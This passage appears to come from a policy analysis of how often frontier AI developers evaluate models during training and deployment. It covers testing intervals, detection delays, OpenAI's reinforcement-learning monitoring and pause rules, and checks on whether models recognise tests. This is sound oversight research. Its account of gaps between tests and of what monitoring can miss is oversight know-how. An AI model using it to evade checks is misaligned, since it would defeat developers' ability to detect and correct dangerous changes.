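Early safety policies from three developers typically scheduled tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI promised to run an evaluation at every doubling of effective compute during training. Anthropic's earlier rule was to evaluate after every fourfold increase in compute or every three months, though a commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* pointed out that it was unclear whether the three-month limit applied during a training run.

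OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer sets a testing interval in its main text. OpenAI commits to running automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It will also select "an appropriate checkpoint" to evaluate during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the automated results are not enough, an internal safety group can request a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. This is an adaptive schedule in outline, but it relies on OpenAI forecasting the danger well enough to know when to test. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the highest risk level, "Critical", but it doesn't specify how often to check whether a model has reached it.

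OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, adds lighter tests "from time to time". OpenAI may run these when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

Anthropic's fixed interval is also for reports. The company has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, and internally deployed ones if they pose significant additional risks. A model still in training may fall into neither group, so the reports may not cover it.

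Such intervals are very long for detecting a small change. At one evaluation every three months, the ten evaluations in the running example would take two and a half years. Larger tests would help, but even with unlimited questions, a limit that gives one false alarm in 20 tests would have only about a 50% chance of catching the 5-point jump at each test, so the mean delay would be more than four months. A 25-point jump would be obvious at the first test, so quarterly testing may be enough for large and lasting changes if training is slow.

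Intervals based on compute have a different weakness, which is that the gaps between tests grow during the run. If every step uses the same amount of compute and the model is tested each time total compute doubles, the last gap covers half of the run. With tests at steps 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000, a change just after step 60,000 would go untested for almost 40,000 steps. If the model were tested only each time compute quadrupled, the last gap would cover three quarters of the run.

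OpenAI's commitments are much stricter for misbehaviour that its monitors can detect during reinforcement learning. Since August 2026, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. At 30 seconds per step, training would advance 120 steps in that hour. Monitoring can miss a dangerous capability that the model doesn't use in its training tasks, so targeted tests are still needed.

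OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and a system that can pause a run automatically. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. A review between stages can catch a change that happened during training, but it may come long after the change began.

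Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks gives a maximum number of training steps between capability tests, a target for the detection delay, or an acceptable rate of false alarms. "Materially changed" has no statistical definition, so two teams could look at the same scores and disagree about whether to run an extra test. OpenAI may test far more often than it promises, but outsiders can't calculate the detection delay from the commitments alone.

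Outside assessors may be able to check some of this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints and evaluation results. They will be able to date a change more precisely if those checkpoints are close together.
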